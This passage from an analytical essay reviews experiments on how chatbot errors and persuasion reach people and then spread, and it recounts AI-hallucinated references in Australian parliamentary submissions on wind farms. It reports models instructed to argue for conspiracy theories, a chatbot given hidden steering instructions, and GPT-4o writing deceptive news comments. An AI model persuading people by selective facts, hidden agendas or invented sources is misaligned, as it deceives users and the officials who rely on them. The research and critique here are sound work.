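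In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common after accurate conversations than after misleading ones, a difference the averages don't show. Of the people who heard arguments against a theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading conversations mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the accurate ones led some people to give it up almost entirely.

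Participants showed little sign of noticing anything wrong. In the first two experiments, they rated the misleading LLM as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, perhaps because it supported an idea they already found plausible. However, an analysis that pooled all four experiments favoured the LLM that argued against the theories.

People who trusted AI more moved further in the direction the LLM pushed them, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. Yazan and colleagues found much the same with multiple-choice questions. Frequent AI users moved less, which is a little surprising because regular users in the UK survey trusted chatbots much more. Experience may make people more critical of particular answers even when their general trust is high.

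The LLM could persuade people without saying much that was false. Only 23% of the standard model's checkable claims in favour of a theory were clearly untrue, and the share fell to 6% when the researchers told it to use accurate arguments. It still raised belief by 4.6 points, mainly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Climate change is easy to misrepresent in this way. A chatbot would leave a non-expert with a false impression if it said only that the climate has changed naturally in the past, that carbon dioxide makes up a tiny fraction of the air, and that projections of future warming have wide ranges, all of which is true.

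This is a serious problem for the hopeful view, because "mostly right" usually means that most of the individual statements are correct. A fact-checker who went through such an answer line by line would give it a high score. A reader who checked each statement and found it correct might become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Costello and colleagues also found that people could recover from the misleading conversations. Participants who had heard false claims from the version without safeguards had a second conversation, in which the LLM told them it had misled them and rebutted each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

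These corrections came immediately after the error, from a system that had a record of the whole conversation. People rarely get such corrections when a chatbot makes an error in a private conversation. Still, the results suggest that people don't keep a false belief just because an AI argued for it well.

Whether a model will argue for a falsehood depends on how its developer built it. The researchers told GPT-5.2 and the three other newer models that they could invent evidence. When told to support a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. About 4% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 80% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models have since been replaced, so the ranking may no longer hold, but GPT-5.2's results show that a capable model can refuse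 to mislead people and still inform them well.

### Laboratory effects and ordinary use

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to discuss a particular subject. Outside an experiment, people may rarely have such conversations, and a chatbot that kept raising a subject nobody asked about would soon annoy them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They studied deliberate steering rather than accidental errors, and their subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

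The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

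Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up, even though the researchers had chosen it because it relates to everyday subjects like work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group with the hidden instructions had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot, but basic income still never came up for 40% of the group. Overall, it appeared in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

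Rarity does not explain the whole difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for the people the argument actually reached:

**0.034 / 0.51 = about 0.07 standard deviations**

This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income in each conversation, against 212 in the open one. Their effect had also had time to fade, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of the hidden arguments was about twice as large, at 0.14, but this group was not randomly selected.

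Participants whose chatbot had hidden instructions were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the other participants trusted theirs, so suspecting bias had little effect on their trust over the eight weeks.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots. The same reasoning suggests that they overstate the benefits too. The LLM in Czarnek and colleagues' experiment could address people's doubts because the researchers had asked them to write them down. Outside an experiment, someone who thinks global warming is a natural cycle may never mention that belief to a chatbot.

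Climate questions differ from the hidden arguments about basic income in that the user brings up the subject. A person who asks why the seas are rising gets a whole answer about it rather than a passing remark in a conversation about something else. In a smaller test within the same project, which comes closer to this situation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or stressed the benefits. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If slanted climate answers have a similar effect, one conversation would change attitudes modestly, and over half of the change would last at least a few weeks.

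Accidental errors could also do harm that doesn't show up in people's average attitude. Hidden persuasion pushes each person in a chosen direction, and the researchers knew which direction to look for, but a chatbot's mistakes may mislead different users in different directions. If it told half of them that average sea level rose by 10 centimetres between 1901 and 2018, and the other half that it rose by 30, their average belief would match the IPCC's estimate of 20 centimetres even though all of them were wrong.

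## Experiments on how AI influence reaches other people

Someone who believes a chatbot's error spreads it only by telling others. The share of accepted errors that people repeat is one factor in the product that describes an error's path, but no experiment seems to have measured it, on climate or any other subject. An experiment could measure it directly by giving people a wrong answer, letting them talk to others who had not seen it, and recording whether the error came up. Researchers have so far tested related questions, such as whom people listen to after a bot joins their network and what news they would share after reading AI-written comments. Two of these experiments touched on the environment, but none tested claims about climate science.

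### A bot among the contacts

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, studied 1,265 people in the US between October and December 2024, around the presidential election. Participants joined live in batches of 10 to 28 and judged statements about immigration, inflation, population, or fuel and oil. The statement closest to climate change was the false claim that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of all cars on US roads.

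Each participant completed three rounds, each with a new statement. They first rated how much they believed the statement on a five-point scale and wrote their reasons. They then read three other entries and could change their rating. In the control group, all three entries came from other participants, while in the treatment group one came from a bot. Finally, participants saw six entries, including the three they had just read, and chose three of the authors to follow. Those authors were more likely to appear again in the next round.

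The bot ran on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told it whether each statement was true, so it always gave the correct rating. It wrote up to four sentences, drawing on a database of more than 70,000 news articles. A separate program predicted which news sources and style of argument the participant would prefer, and the bot used those. Its explanations were sometimes flawed. One sample reply counted Hawaii among the West Coast states, and another rebutted the wrong statement.

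On average, participants with a bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 points in the control group. The difference of 0.25 points is equivalent to one extra person in four moving one step on the scale. One table in the paper shows the larger shift in the control group, but its labels are evidently swapped, because the text and several more detailed tables show the opposite.

It's not clear how much of this effect depended on AI. The bot took the place of an ordinary participant who might have been wrong, and a well-informed person with the same articles could perhaps have done as well. The experiment also didn't compare the bot with an unpersonalised one, so it can't show whether tailoring the message helped.

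### Whom people chose to follow

In the treatment group, 70.2% of participants followed the bot at least once, and 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds. Participants had to choose three of six entries each time, so someone choosing at random would follow the bot in half of the rounds on average. At that rate, 87.5% of participants would follow it at least once, which is more than the 70.2% observed.

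Participants seem to have split over whether to follow the bot. About 30% never followed it and about 38% followed it every time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance in each group. Part of this is probably habit, since participants stayed connected to the bot unless they chose to unfollow it. Overall, they followed it in roughly 55% of rounds, an estimate based on how far beliefs shifted in rounds with and without a follow. Proma and colleagues found no significant difference between how often people followed the bot and how often control participants followed the most accurate person available to them.

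The researchers also wanted to know whether the bot changed which people participants followed. For each contact, they took the distance between that contact's first rating and the truth, from 0 (exactly right) to 4 (as wrong as possible), and calculated what they call a follow signal:

**follow signal = average distance from the truth of the contacts followed, leaving out the most accurate one**

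Proma and colleagues then averaged this measure over the three rounds. The average was 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group (lower is better). The researchers conclude that people with a bot also chose more accurate human contacts.

The calculation leaves out each participant's most accurate contact because the bot always scored 0 and would otherwise have lowered the average by itself. But this treats the two groups differently. Suppose the available people are 1, 2 and 3 points from the truth. If a control participant follows all three, the calculation drops the most accurate one and gives a follow signal of 2.5. If someone follows the bot and two of these people at random, it drops only the bot and gives 2.0 on average.

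In this example, following the bot lowers the signal by 0.5 even though nobody has become better at choosing people. If participants follow it in 55% of rounds, the groups differ by a little under 0.3, more than half of the reported 0.46. These numbers are invented, so the true share could be smaller or larger. Comparing the average of all human contacts in each group would be fairer. Until someone does that, the evidence that the bot improved people's choice of human contacts is fairly weak.

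### Whether a claim could pass between participants

Participants wrote their entries before they saw the bot's message, and other participants read those original entries. If the bot convinced someone that a statement was false, no one else in the round saw that person's new rating. The bot could change what a person believed and whom they followed, but participants could not pass its claim about that statement on to each other.

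The bot's influence could only have reached other people from one round to the next. All three statements in a session were about the same topic, and some were closely related. For example, one said that only ten states had gained population in 2023, and another that US population trends had never recovered since 2020. Someone who learned from the bot that one was false would have had a reason to doubt the other, and might have said so in the next round's entry for others to read. This could also have made the available contacts more accurate and lowered the follow signal. Comparing the two groups' first ratings in later rounds would show whether this happened, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

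Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot with malicious instructions could plausibly spread misinformation. This is an inference, because every bot in their experiment gave the correct rating. The inference is reasonable for direct persuasion, since Costello and colleagues found that an LLM could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it. It is harder to predict whether people would keep following an inaccurate bot. If they followed this one because it was accurate, they might stop following one that was often wrong, provided they could recognize its errors.

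Researchers can't fill this gap with simulated people either. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2026), 12 LLMs failed to reproduce the human behaviour seen in an established study of how people change their beliefs in a social network. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), a study of persuasion about pro-environmental behaviour, found that simulated people were much more willing to pass on information than real people, whose willingness barely changed after talking to a chatbot.

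### From a chatbot into a conversation

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came closer to tracing how one person's conversation with a chatbot carries over into a conversation with someone else. The 83 participants, all students, discussed whether economic growth can help environmental protection, first with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and then with a person. The chatbot either opposed whatever they argued, reinforced it, or gave arguments on both sides. The discussion with the person took place by text and lasted about ten minutes. Unknown to the participants, this person worked for the researchers and followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards a consensus.

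| Result | Balanced chatbot | Opposing chatbot | Reinforcing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their stance after the chatbot | 31% | 59% | 33% |
| Replies to the person that expressed agreement | 39% | 31% | 49% |
| Replies to the person that expressed disagreement | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.49 | 4.56 | 5.17 |

The researchers recorded changes of stance before the human discussion began, so the 59% is evidence that participants entered the discussion with altered views, but not that those views survived it or influenced the other person. The figure also includes people who only became unsure. About a third of participants changed their stance even when the chatbot agreed with them, so an opposing chatbot probably added 25 to 30 percentage points to the share who would have changed anyway. The difference was significant only in comparison with the balanced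 chatbot.

People trusted the opposing chatbot least, although it changed the most opinions, which matches the pattern among doubters in the early GPT-3 experiment.

The chatbots' effect on how people spoke did carry over. Participants expressed agreement in 49% of their replies after talking with the reinforcing chatbot and in 31% after the opposing one. Neither figure differed reliably from the 39% after the balanced chatbot, so it's unclear whether reinforcement made people more agreeable, opposition made them less so, or both. The statistical test also treated 502 replies from only 83 people as independent, which overstates how certain the result is.

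The researchers did not measure whether participants repeated false statements or reused the chatbot's arguments. Participants replied to a script of ordinary arguments, and the researchers chose a question with no definitive answer, partly to limit the effect of hallucinations. In principle, errors could still spread this way if people accept the next person's claims more readily after an agreeable conversation with a chatbot.

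In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) counted the arguments raised in group discussions. Their two experiments had 1,786 and 2,611 participants, who spent ten minutes in groups of four or five discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it posted an argument that nobody had made.

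In the first experiment, groups with the bot made 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The bot introduced three arguments per discussion, so if the extra 1.5 all came from the bot, people took up about half of the arguments it introduced. In the second experiment, the increase ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 arguments, and the bot had a clear effect on individual participants only when it appeared as a moderator. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference.

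This is probably the best evidence that people will bring up something an AI has just told them, but it doesn't show an error spreading. The arguments were reasonable, and the count included replies to them, even those that rejected the bot's point. Everyone in the group had already read the bot's message, so repeating it didn't spread it to anyone new.

### Sharing after a wrong verdict

Other experiments asked people what they would share, usually on social media. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing what people share after an AI mistake. In the experiment, 2,159 people in the US saw 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some also saw a verdict on each headline from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another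 said whether they would share it.

ChatGPT wrongly called four of the 20 true headlines false. Belief in those headlines fell by about 13 percentage points, but there was no clear change in willingness to share them. Willingness to share rose by about 10 points for false headlines on which ChatGPT was unsure, though there were only two of these. People may have taken the lack of a "false" verdict as mild support. When ChatGPT correctly called true headlines true, willingness to share them also rose, by about 11 points.

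In the experiment, ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the results don't show what happens when a person reads a false claim, asks an AI about it and gets a confident yes. That is the most important case for chatbot errors. The experiment also measured whether people would share the headline, not whether they would repeat ChatGPT's explanation. It used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

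### AI-written comments on the news

People may also see an AI's errors without using a chatbot. In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) had 176 people read political news stories with comments underneath, judge whether each story was real, and rate how likely they were to share it. The control group saw three comments by people on each story. A second group saw three extra comments by GPT-4o, and a third saw three GPT-4o replies to the human comments. GPT-4o always argued that real stories were fake and fake stories were real.

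Participants in both AI groups were worse at telling real news from fake. Each person's score was the share of real stories they called real minus the share of fake stories they called real. The AI comments lowered this score by 0.61 standard deviations and the AI replies by 0.73, both fairly large effects. The score fell most when the story conflicted with the reader's politics, perhaps because the reader then wanted to believe the AI's false claim.

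Willingness to share real news also fell, by 0.44 standard deviations with AI comments and 0.19 with AI replies, while willingness to share fake news did not change significantly. The product for the path of an error counts only people who hear something false, so it misses the harm done when accurate information spreads less.

In the earlier example, 36 people heard an error and 324 heard something true. If misleading comments cut the share of people who repeat correct answers from 20% to 15%, the number who hear something true would fall to 243. That drop of 81 is more than twice the number who hear an error.

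Participants were told they were reviewing the stories with other people, so their reaction doesn't measure trust in AI. The experiment had no comparison group that saw misleading comments written by people, which might have worked just as well. The AI contradicted the truth on every story, whereas a person who posts a chatbot's climate answer in good faith will usually post something accurate. The results therefore apply better to a deliberate campaign than to errors spread by accident.

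### When people would pass something on

Whether people share a claim depends partly on why they were using AI. *Who Is Spreading AI-Generated Health Rumors?* (Xie, 2025) compared people who used AI to gain knowledge with people who used it for company. Those who wanted knowledge were more willing to share health rumours, and frightening rumours were easier to pass on than hopeful ones. More altruistic people were more willing to share in the companionship setting but less willing in the knowledge setting, possibly because they were also more careful with information.

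Most climate questions people ask chatbots are closer to the knowledge setting. If fear works the same way with climate claims, an answer that exaggerates a danger would spread further than one that understates it. This is only an analogy, because a rumour about a disease concerns the reader's own body and an answer about sea level in 2100 usually doesn't.

In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants were less willing to share videos they believed were AI-generated, whether or not the videos actually were. The same reluctance could slow the spread of a chatbot's answer if the person sharing it says where it came from. But if that person rewords the answer or repeats it in conversation without naming the source, others won't have that reason to hesitate before passing it on.

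People are much less willing to recommend a chatbot after learning that its answer was wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the average willingness to recommend was 3.32 after people learned that an answer was correct and 1.60 after they learned that it was incorrect. Without such feedback, people may go on recommending a chatbot that has misled them. A recommendation also spreads trust in the chatbot, which can expose other people to errors that the first user never saw.

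Chatbots can also make people less willing to share false claims. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a three-country experiment in which using a chatbot lowered this willingness by 0.12 standard deviations. Static text and a set of links had nearly the same effect (0.11 and 0.12), so the benefit did not depend on the conversation. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of the harm in the experiment with misleading comments, where the researchers had told the AI to deceive.

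All of these results are about what people said they intended to do. Someone may tick "very likely to share" and then post nothing, or may repeat a claim in conversation without having planned to.

### Answers that others can already see

On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok in a public thread, where other people can read its answer without anyone repeating it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies within threads, and 18% asked Grok to verify something. Science came up in about 22% of exchanges, though the researchers did not count climate separately.

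Most of Grok's replies reached only small audiences, and 77% of users called on it only once. A typical error would therefore have few readers besides the person who asked. Total readership could still be large because there are so many replies. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and the bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. If each answer had ten extra readers (a made-up figure for illustration), the answers would have been read more than 15 million times by people who hadn't asked for them.

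It is hard to say how many of the answers were wrong. On 188 posts, Grok's verdict matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. The posts were evidently difficult to judge, so Grok's disagreements with a fact-checker can't all count as errors. Unlike in a private chat, another user who spots a mistake in a public reply can correct it in the same thread.

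### What a direct test would involve

Researchers can already study how AI influence reaches other people with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant or model retells what the previous one passed on. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used chains that mixed people and AI, but the task was to make a story as creative as possible, so accuracy didn't matter. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models retold texts to other models, and people read only the end result.

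For climate errors, even a chain of two people would help. One person would ask a chatbot about sea-level rise and receive either the correct figure or a wrong one, chosen at random. They would then talk to a partner who had not seen the answer, and the partner would later answer the same question alone. The comparison between the two groups of partners would give the effect of the error on people who never used the chatbot:

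**second-hand effect = share of partners who give the wrong figure after an error − share who give it after a correct answer**

If 14% of partners gave the wrong figure after an AI error and 5% gave it without one, the second-hand effect would be 9 percentage points. That number would reflect whether the first person accepted the error, whether they repeated it, and whether the second person believed it. Recording the conversations would let researchers separate these steps and see how often the first person added "according to ChatGPT" or misremembered the figure.

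It would be hard to make the conversation natural. If researchers told the pairs to discuss sea level, nearly everyone would mention the figure, far more often than in daily life. If they let people talk about anything, the subject might hardly ever come up, as happened with basic income in Velez and colleagues' experiment. A useful compromise might be to give the pair a task for which the answer is relevant but not essential, such as planning a talk for a local group. The researchers would also have to correct both people afterwards.

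A partner's answer after one conversation could still understate the eventual effect, because people often hear a claim more than once. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes experiments, not involving AI, in which 172 people read claims about climate and weather. A single repetition made claims, including those of climate sceptics, seem more true, even to participants who accepted the scientific consensus and were very worried about climate change. Someone who doubts a chatbot's error when they hear it from a friend may find it more believable when they hear it again from a colleague, even if both got it from the same chatbot.

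## AI-written submissions to the Australian parliament

In 2025, an Australian campaign group that had used AI in its submissions to governments and parliament turned out to have cited studies, a wind farm and public bodies that did not exist. The case shows false references moving from private use into documents that officials and politicians were supposed to rely on. Unlike the experiments, it has no control group, and several of its steps cannot be measured.

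The group, Rainforest Reserves Australia, describes itself as a conservation charity. It began by planting trees and then turned to opposing wind and solar projects in regional Australia, according to *‘Sloppy’, ‘misleading’, and funded by whom?*, a commentary on the renewable energy news site RenewEconomy. The group says it wants to cut carbon emissions, preferably with nuclear power. Its errors were therefore mostly about energy projects, not about whether humans are warming the planet.

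A submission is a written statement that anyone can send to a parliamentary committee or government agency about a subject it is examining. Committees normally publish the submissions they accept and draw on them in their reports. In July 2025, the Australian Senate set up a committee to investigate misinformation about climate change and energy. The committee published 243 submissions, and the Senate's *Appendix 1* lists the group's submission as number 14.

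### How the false references came to light

Guardian Australia first reported in October 2025 that the group had used AI in submissions to several inquiries, including the Senate's, and that the submissions named a nonexistent wind farm and nonexistent authorities. They also cited articles that the supposed publisher said did not exist, and academics complained that the group had misrepresented their work. Drilled, which reports on opposition to climate policy, also described the Senate submission as written using AI and said it referred to an imaginary wind farm and scientific articles that did not exist.

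An LLM could easily have invented the articles. Searching for their titles would have shown that they don't exist, but it would not have caught the misrepresented studies, because those studies are real.

Robert Brulle, an American sociologist who studies organised opposition to climate action, replied to the group's submission. The committee received his reply on 28 October 2025 as an "adverse comment response", a reply from someone whom a submission has criticised or shown in a bad light. The Senate's list of submissions shows it directly under the group's entry, so people who start from the list will see that somebody objected, but people who receive only the submission, for example as an email attachment, will not.

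In November, the committee questioned the group in person. Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator and the committee's deputy chair, asked about a different document, the group's submission to the Queensland government against the Moonlight Range wind farm. She said seven of its 15 references were completely false. One was to a 2018 report, attributed to Queensland's Environmental Protection Agency, on contamination at the "Oakey wind farm". According to Ananda-Rajah, neither the wind farm nor the agency exists. Oakey is a real Queensland town, known for groundwater contamination from firefighting foam used at an army base, so the reference looks like the kind of plausible mix of real and false details that LLMs produce.

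Seven false references out of 15 is a high share even for a chatbot. The highest rate of hallucinated references in the CLINB benchmark was 25%. At that rate, a list of 15 would contain seven or more false references only about 6% of the time if the errors were independent. The group may have used a weaker model, or one invented reference may have made others more likely. Ananda-Rajah also had good reason to ask about the worst document she could find, so this 47% share is a poor guide to the group's other submissions.

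### The group's explanation

The group's vice-president told the committee that he had not written the submission and that the question distracted from the major issue. The group deferred some questions, then conceded that "minor factual corrections may be necessary" but insisted that its broader claims about environmental damage were accurate. When asked about its use of AI, it said that a person had written the text and AI had edited it.

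This could be true of the prose, but it wouldn't explain the references. Someone who writes a submission from sources has those sources before the editing starts. A chatbot asked to tidy the wording might garble a title or a year, but the author could then produce the original. If there was no original, the reference came from the chatbot or from a person who made it up or copied it from somewhere unreliable. A request to "strengthen" a draft could easily lead a chatbot to add made-up references, since a model may treat more references as an improvement.

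Whether the corrections are minor depends on what each reference supported. Removing the Oakey report would change little if the submission also cited three genuine studies of contamination. But if the report was the only evidence that a wind farm had contaminated land, that claim would be unsupported.

It is also unclear who used the AI. Rainforest Reserves Australia's web page *Submissions to Government* credits a series of submissions to a volunteer with a PhD, whom it describes as an environmental research strategist. This doesn't establish who wrote the Moonlight Range submission or typed the prompts. But the group seems to have used AI quite routinely. In *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (2026), Christian Downie of the Australian National University noted that even its 1,500-word reply to the media was AI-assisted.

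### Who relied on the documents

The most serious allegation is that false references helped to stop a wind farm. The Queensland government cancelled the Moonlight Range project, worth about A$1 billion, earlier in 2025. The group had campaigned against it with an online petition and a website for sending objections. When Ananda-Rajah asked how many objectors lived near the site, the vice-president did not know.

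Ananda-Rajah first asked whether the government might have cancelled the project under false pretences, and later stated that the group's falsified evidence had led to the cancellation. The vice-president denied this and said that the local community had opposed the project independently. The order of events fits either account. To show that the references affected the decision, someone would need evidence that officials read them, believed them and would have decided differently without them. The vice-president said that, to his knowledge, the government had never contacted the group to clarify the questionable information. If so, either the officials didn't notice the false references or they didn't think them important enough to ask about.

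The evidence is better for two other items, although neither is known to involve AI. RE-Alliance, which supports renewable energy, complained that the group's map of renewable projects was inaccurate and that federal politicians and national media had widely cited it. The second item did not involve the group. *Chapter 6* of the Australian Senate committee's report describes an October 2023 Facebook post claiming that a University of Tasmania study had found wind turbines dangerous to whales. The claim circulated in national media and in parliament. The Illawarra Flame, a local news service in New South Wales, investigated and found that the study was fabricated.

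| Item | Problem | Who received or repeated it | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight Range submission | seven of 15 references false, according to Ananda-Rajah | Queensland government; effect on its decision unknown | critics' allegations |
| Submission to the Senate inquiry | nonexistent wind farm and articles | Senate committee, which published it | press reports |
| Map of renewable projects | inaccurate, according to RE-Alliance | federal politicians and national media | none known |
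| Whale study (2023) | invented | Facebook users, national media and parliament | none known |

On this evidence, people most often repeated the two items with no known connection to AI. A map and a frightening claim about whales are easy to pass on, while few people outside government will read a long planning submission. An invented study can reach parliament without a chatbot. AI mainly reduces the work involved. A volunteer can now use it to produce a long document with formal references in an afternoon, and then another for the next inquiry.

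ABC News' *Rainforest Reserves Australia Questioned Over Submissions Against Moonlight Range Wind Farm* (2025) covered the allegations about AI and the nonexistent agencies on or soon after the day of the hearing. Such coverage works as a correction, but the people who see it in the news may not be the people who read the submission.

### Invented sources in committee reports

In a passage on political transparency, the Senate committee's own report also named Rainforest Reserves Australia among those who wanted a public register of lobbyists and their funding. This use is harmless, because the group's citing of imaginary studies elsewhere doesn't make the proposal worse. Relying on such a submission for a fact could be harmful.

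In 2026, the Guardian published an analysis of submissions to Australian parliamentary inquiries, "'Scary': how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia's parliament". According to a summary in AInauten's *‘Scary’*, dozens of submissions misdescribed real research or invented sources, sometimes attributing nonexistent studies to real academics. Some committee reports had already cited submissions in which most of the sources appeared to be hallucinations. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026), a Canadian account of the problem, includes a warning that members of parliament could make decisions based on evidence that does not exist.

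The analysis covered policy submissions in general, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in submissions on climate or energy. "Dozens" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many submissions the journalists examined. The Senate's climate inquiry alone published 243, and even 50 bad submissions would be a small share if they came from many inquiries of that size. The true number could be higher than the Guardian's, though, because wrong summaries of real papers take much longer to find than citations of papers that don't exist.

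A committee report can make an invented source harder to trace. Suppose a submission cites an imaginary study to claim that wind farms halve nearby crop yields. The committee writes that "some submitters raised concerns about crop yields" and cites the submission. A journalist who checks that footnote will find a real document that raises the concern. They would also have to look up the study cited in the submission to discover that it doesn't exist. Most people would probably stop at the committee's report, which has parliament's authority.

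The committee's wording in this example is accurate, because submitters did raise the concern. Australian committee reports routinely use such phrases to record what people told the committee without endorsing it. But a newspaper might shorten the sentence to "a Senate report raised concerns about crop yields", which makes the committee sound like the source. I don't know of a documented climate case in which this full sequence occurred.

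### What the committee recommended

*The Integrity Gap*, the final report of the Australian Senate's inquiry, made 21 recommendations in March 2026. They include endorsing an international declaration on climate information, supporting regional media, teaching media literacy and improving the data that digital platforms report to the regulator. None deals with AI-written submissions. The committee raised that subject only as a suggestion, in *Chapter 9*, where it acknowledged that people had used AI to prepare submissions to the inquiry.

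It suggested a framework to guide people on using AI in submissions and disclosing that use. For consultations on energy projects, it proposed that agencies could consider where submitters live, and that penalties could discourage large numbers of fraudulent submissions.

A committee could use disclosures of AI use to decide which submissions to examine first, but many people use AI to improve their English or shorten a draft, and their references may be sound. A person who invents references without AI would have nothing to disclose. If people expected disclosure to count against them, the least careful might also be the least likely to admit using AI. Rules about location address a separate problem, which Ananda-Rajah raised, of objectors who live far away. Someone who lives beside a proposed wind farm can still cite a report that doesn't exist.

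Checking a few references would be more direct. If an official had picked three of the 15 references in the Moonlight Range submission at random, the chance of missing all seven false ones would have been:

**(8/15) × (7/14) × (6/13) = 12%**

There was thus an 88% chance that three checks would find at least one false reference. Checking three references in each of a committee's 243 submissions would mean 729 checks, or about 24 hours of work at two minutes apiece. This would catch submissions with many invented references but miss most of those with few. If one reference in 15 were false, three checks would find it only 20% of the time. They also wouldn't detect when a submission misrepresents a real study. Still, three days of a clerk's time seems a small amount of work for an inquiry that held ten public hearings.

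Committees also have to deal with large volumes of email. In his dissent, Senator Matt Canavan of the Nationals noted that the inquiry had received many thousands of emails that it treated as part of a campaign and, following normal practice, did not publish as submissions. Clerks can recognise campaign emails partly because they resemble each other. An LLM could write a different email for every sender, with different arguments and references, which would make campaign emails harder to recognise.

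### The dissenting senators

Five senators signed the committee's view: two from Labor, one Green, one Liberal and one independent. In additional comments, the Australian Greens called for further measures, including compulsory labels on AI-generated content. Three senators to the right of the majority wrote dissenting reports.

Canavan, in *Dissenting report from Senator Matt Canavan*, accused the committee of trying to "bully and cajole people into silence". He argued that most opponents of large wind and solar projects have no particular view on climate science and don't want to see the bush destroyed. He said the committee had treated small community groups as suspects while siding with multinational developers. Pearls and Irritations' *Climate misinformation inquiry stops short on reform* (2026) reported that Malcolm Roberts of One Nation called the inquiry "far and away the worst senate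 inquiry I have experienced".

In *Dissenting report from Senator Ralph Babet*, Babet, of the United Australia Party, argued that nobody has a workable legal definition of misinformation and that governments would use a vague one against legitimate dissent. He quoted Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, who had told the committee that there is no accepted international definition and that writing one into law is extremely difficult. Even the Greens accepted that what people call misinformation can be subjective.

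These objections carry weight in disputes about the cost of renewable energy or the effect of a wind farm on a landscape, but much less when the wind farm doesn't exist. Officials can check whether Oakey has a wind farm without deciding what counts as misinformation, and the answer doesn't depend on anybody's politics. Babet's claim that climate science is never settled is also irrelevant here, because scientific progress doesn't change whether an article exists.

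Canavan's concern about volunteers is more relevant to the remedy. A company can pay a consultant to check every reference before it supports or opposes a project, but a local group may rely on one retired volunteer. The threat of penalties might deter that person from writing. The committee warned against dismissing legitimate concerns, and returning a faulty submission for correction would fit that warning better than a fine.

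### Overtrust, carelessness or motivated use

A person can submit a false reference for different reasons. They may have trusted the chatbot and believed the study was real, which is overtrust. They may have had no firm belief about it and not checked, which is carelessness. Or they may have wanted support for a conclusion they had already reached and cared little whether the study existed. This last case, motivated use, ranges from wishful thinking to deliberate fabrication.

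Motive, overtrust and carelessness can overlap. A campaigner who is sure that wind farms contaminate land has little reason to doubt a report that says they do, so motive makes overtrust more likely. A deadline can make even a moderately trusting person careless.

The reference list alone can't show which explanation is right. Any of them could account for seven false references out of 15, so finding them barely changes how likely each explanation is. Knowing that all seven supported the group's case wouldn't help much either, because a chatbot asked for evidence against wind farms will tend to invent it, and the user may not realize.

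The group's response to the exposure is slightly more informative. Once journalists had publicly identified nonexistent sources, the group could no longer rely on them in good faith, whatever it had believed before. It called the corrections minor and stood by its conclusions. This suggests that the conclusions never depended much on those references, which would fit motivated use. But the response would also fit a group that honestly believed it had plenty of other evidence, or one that was embarrassed in public.

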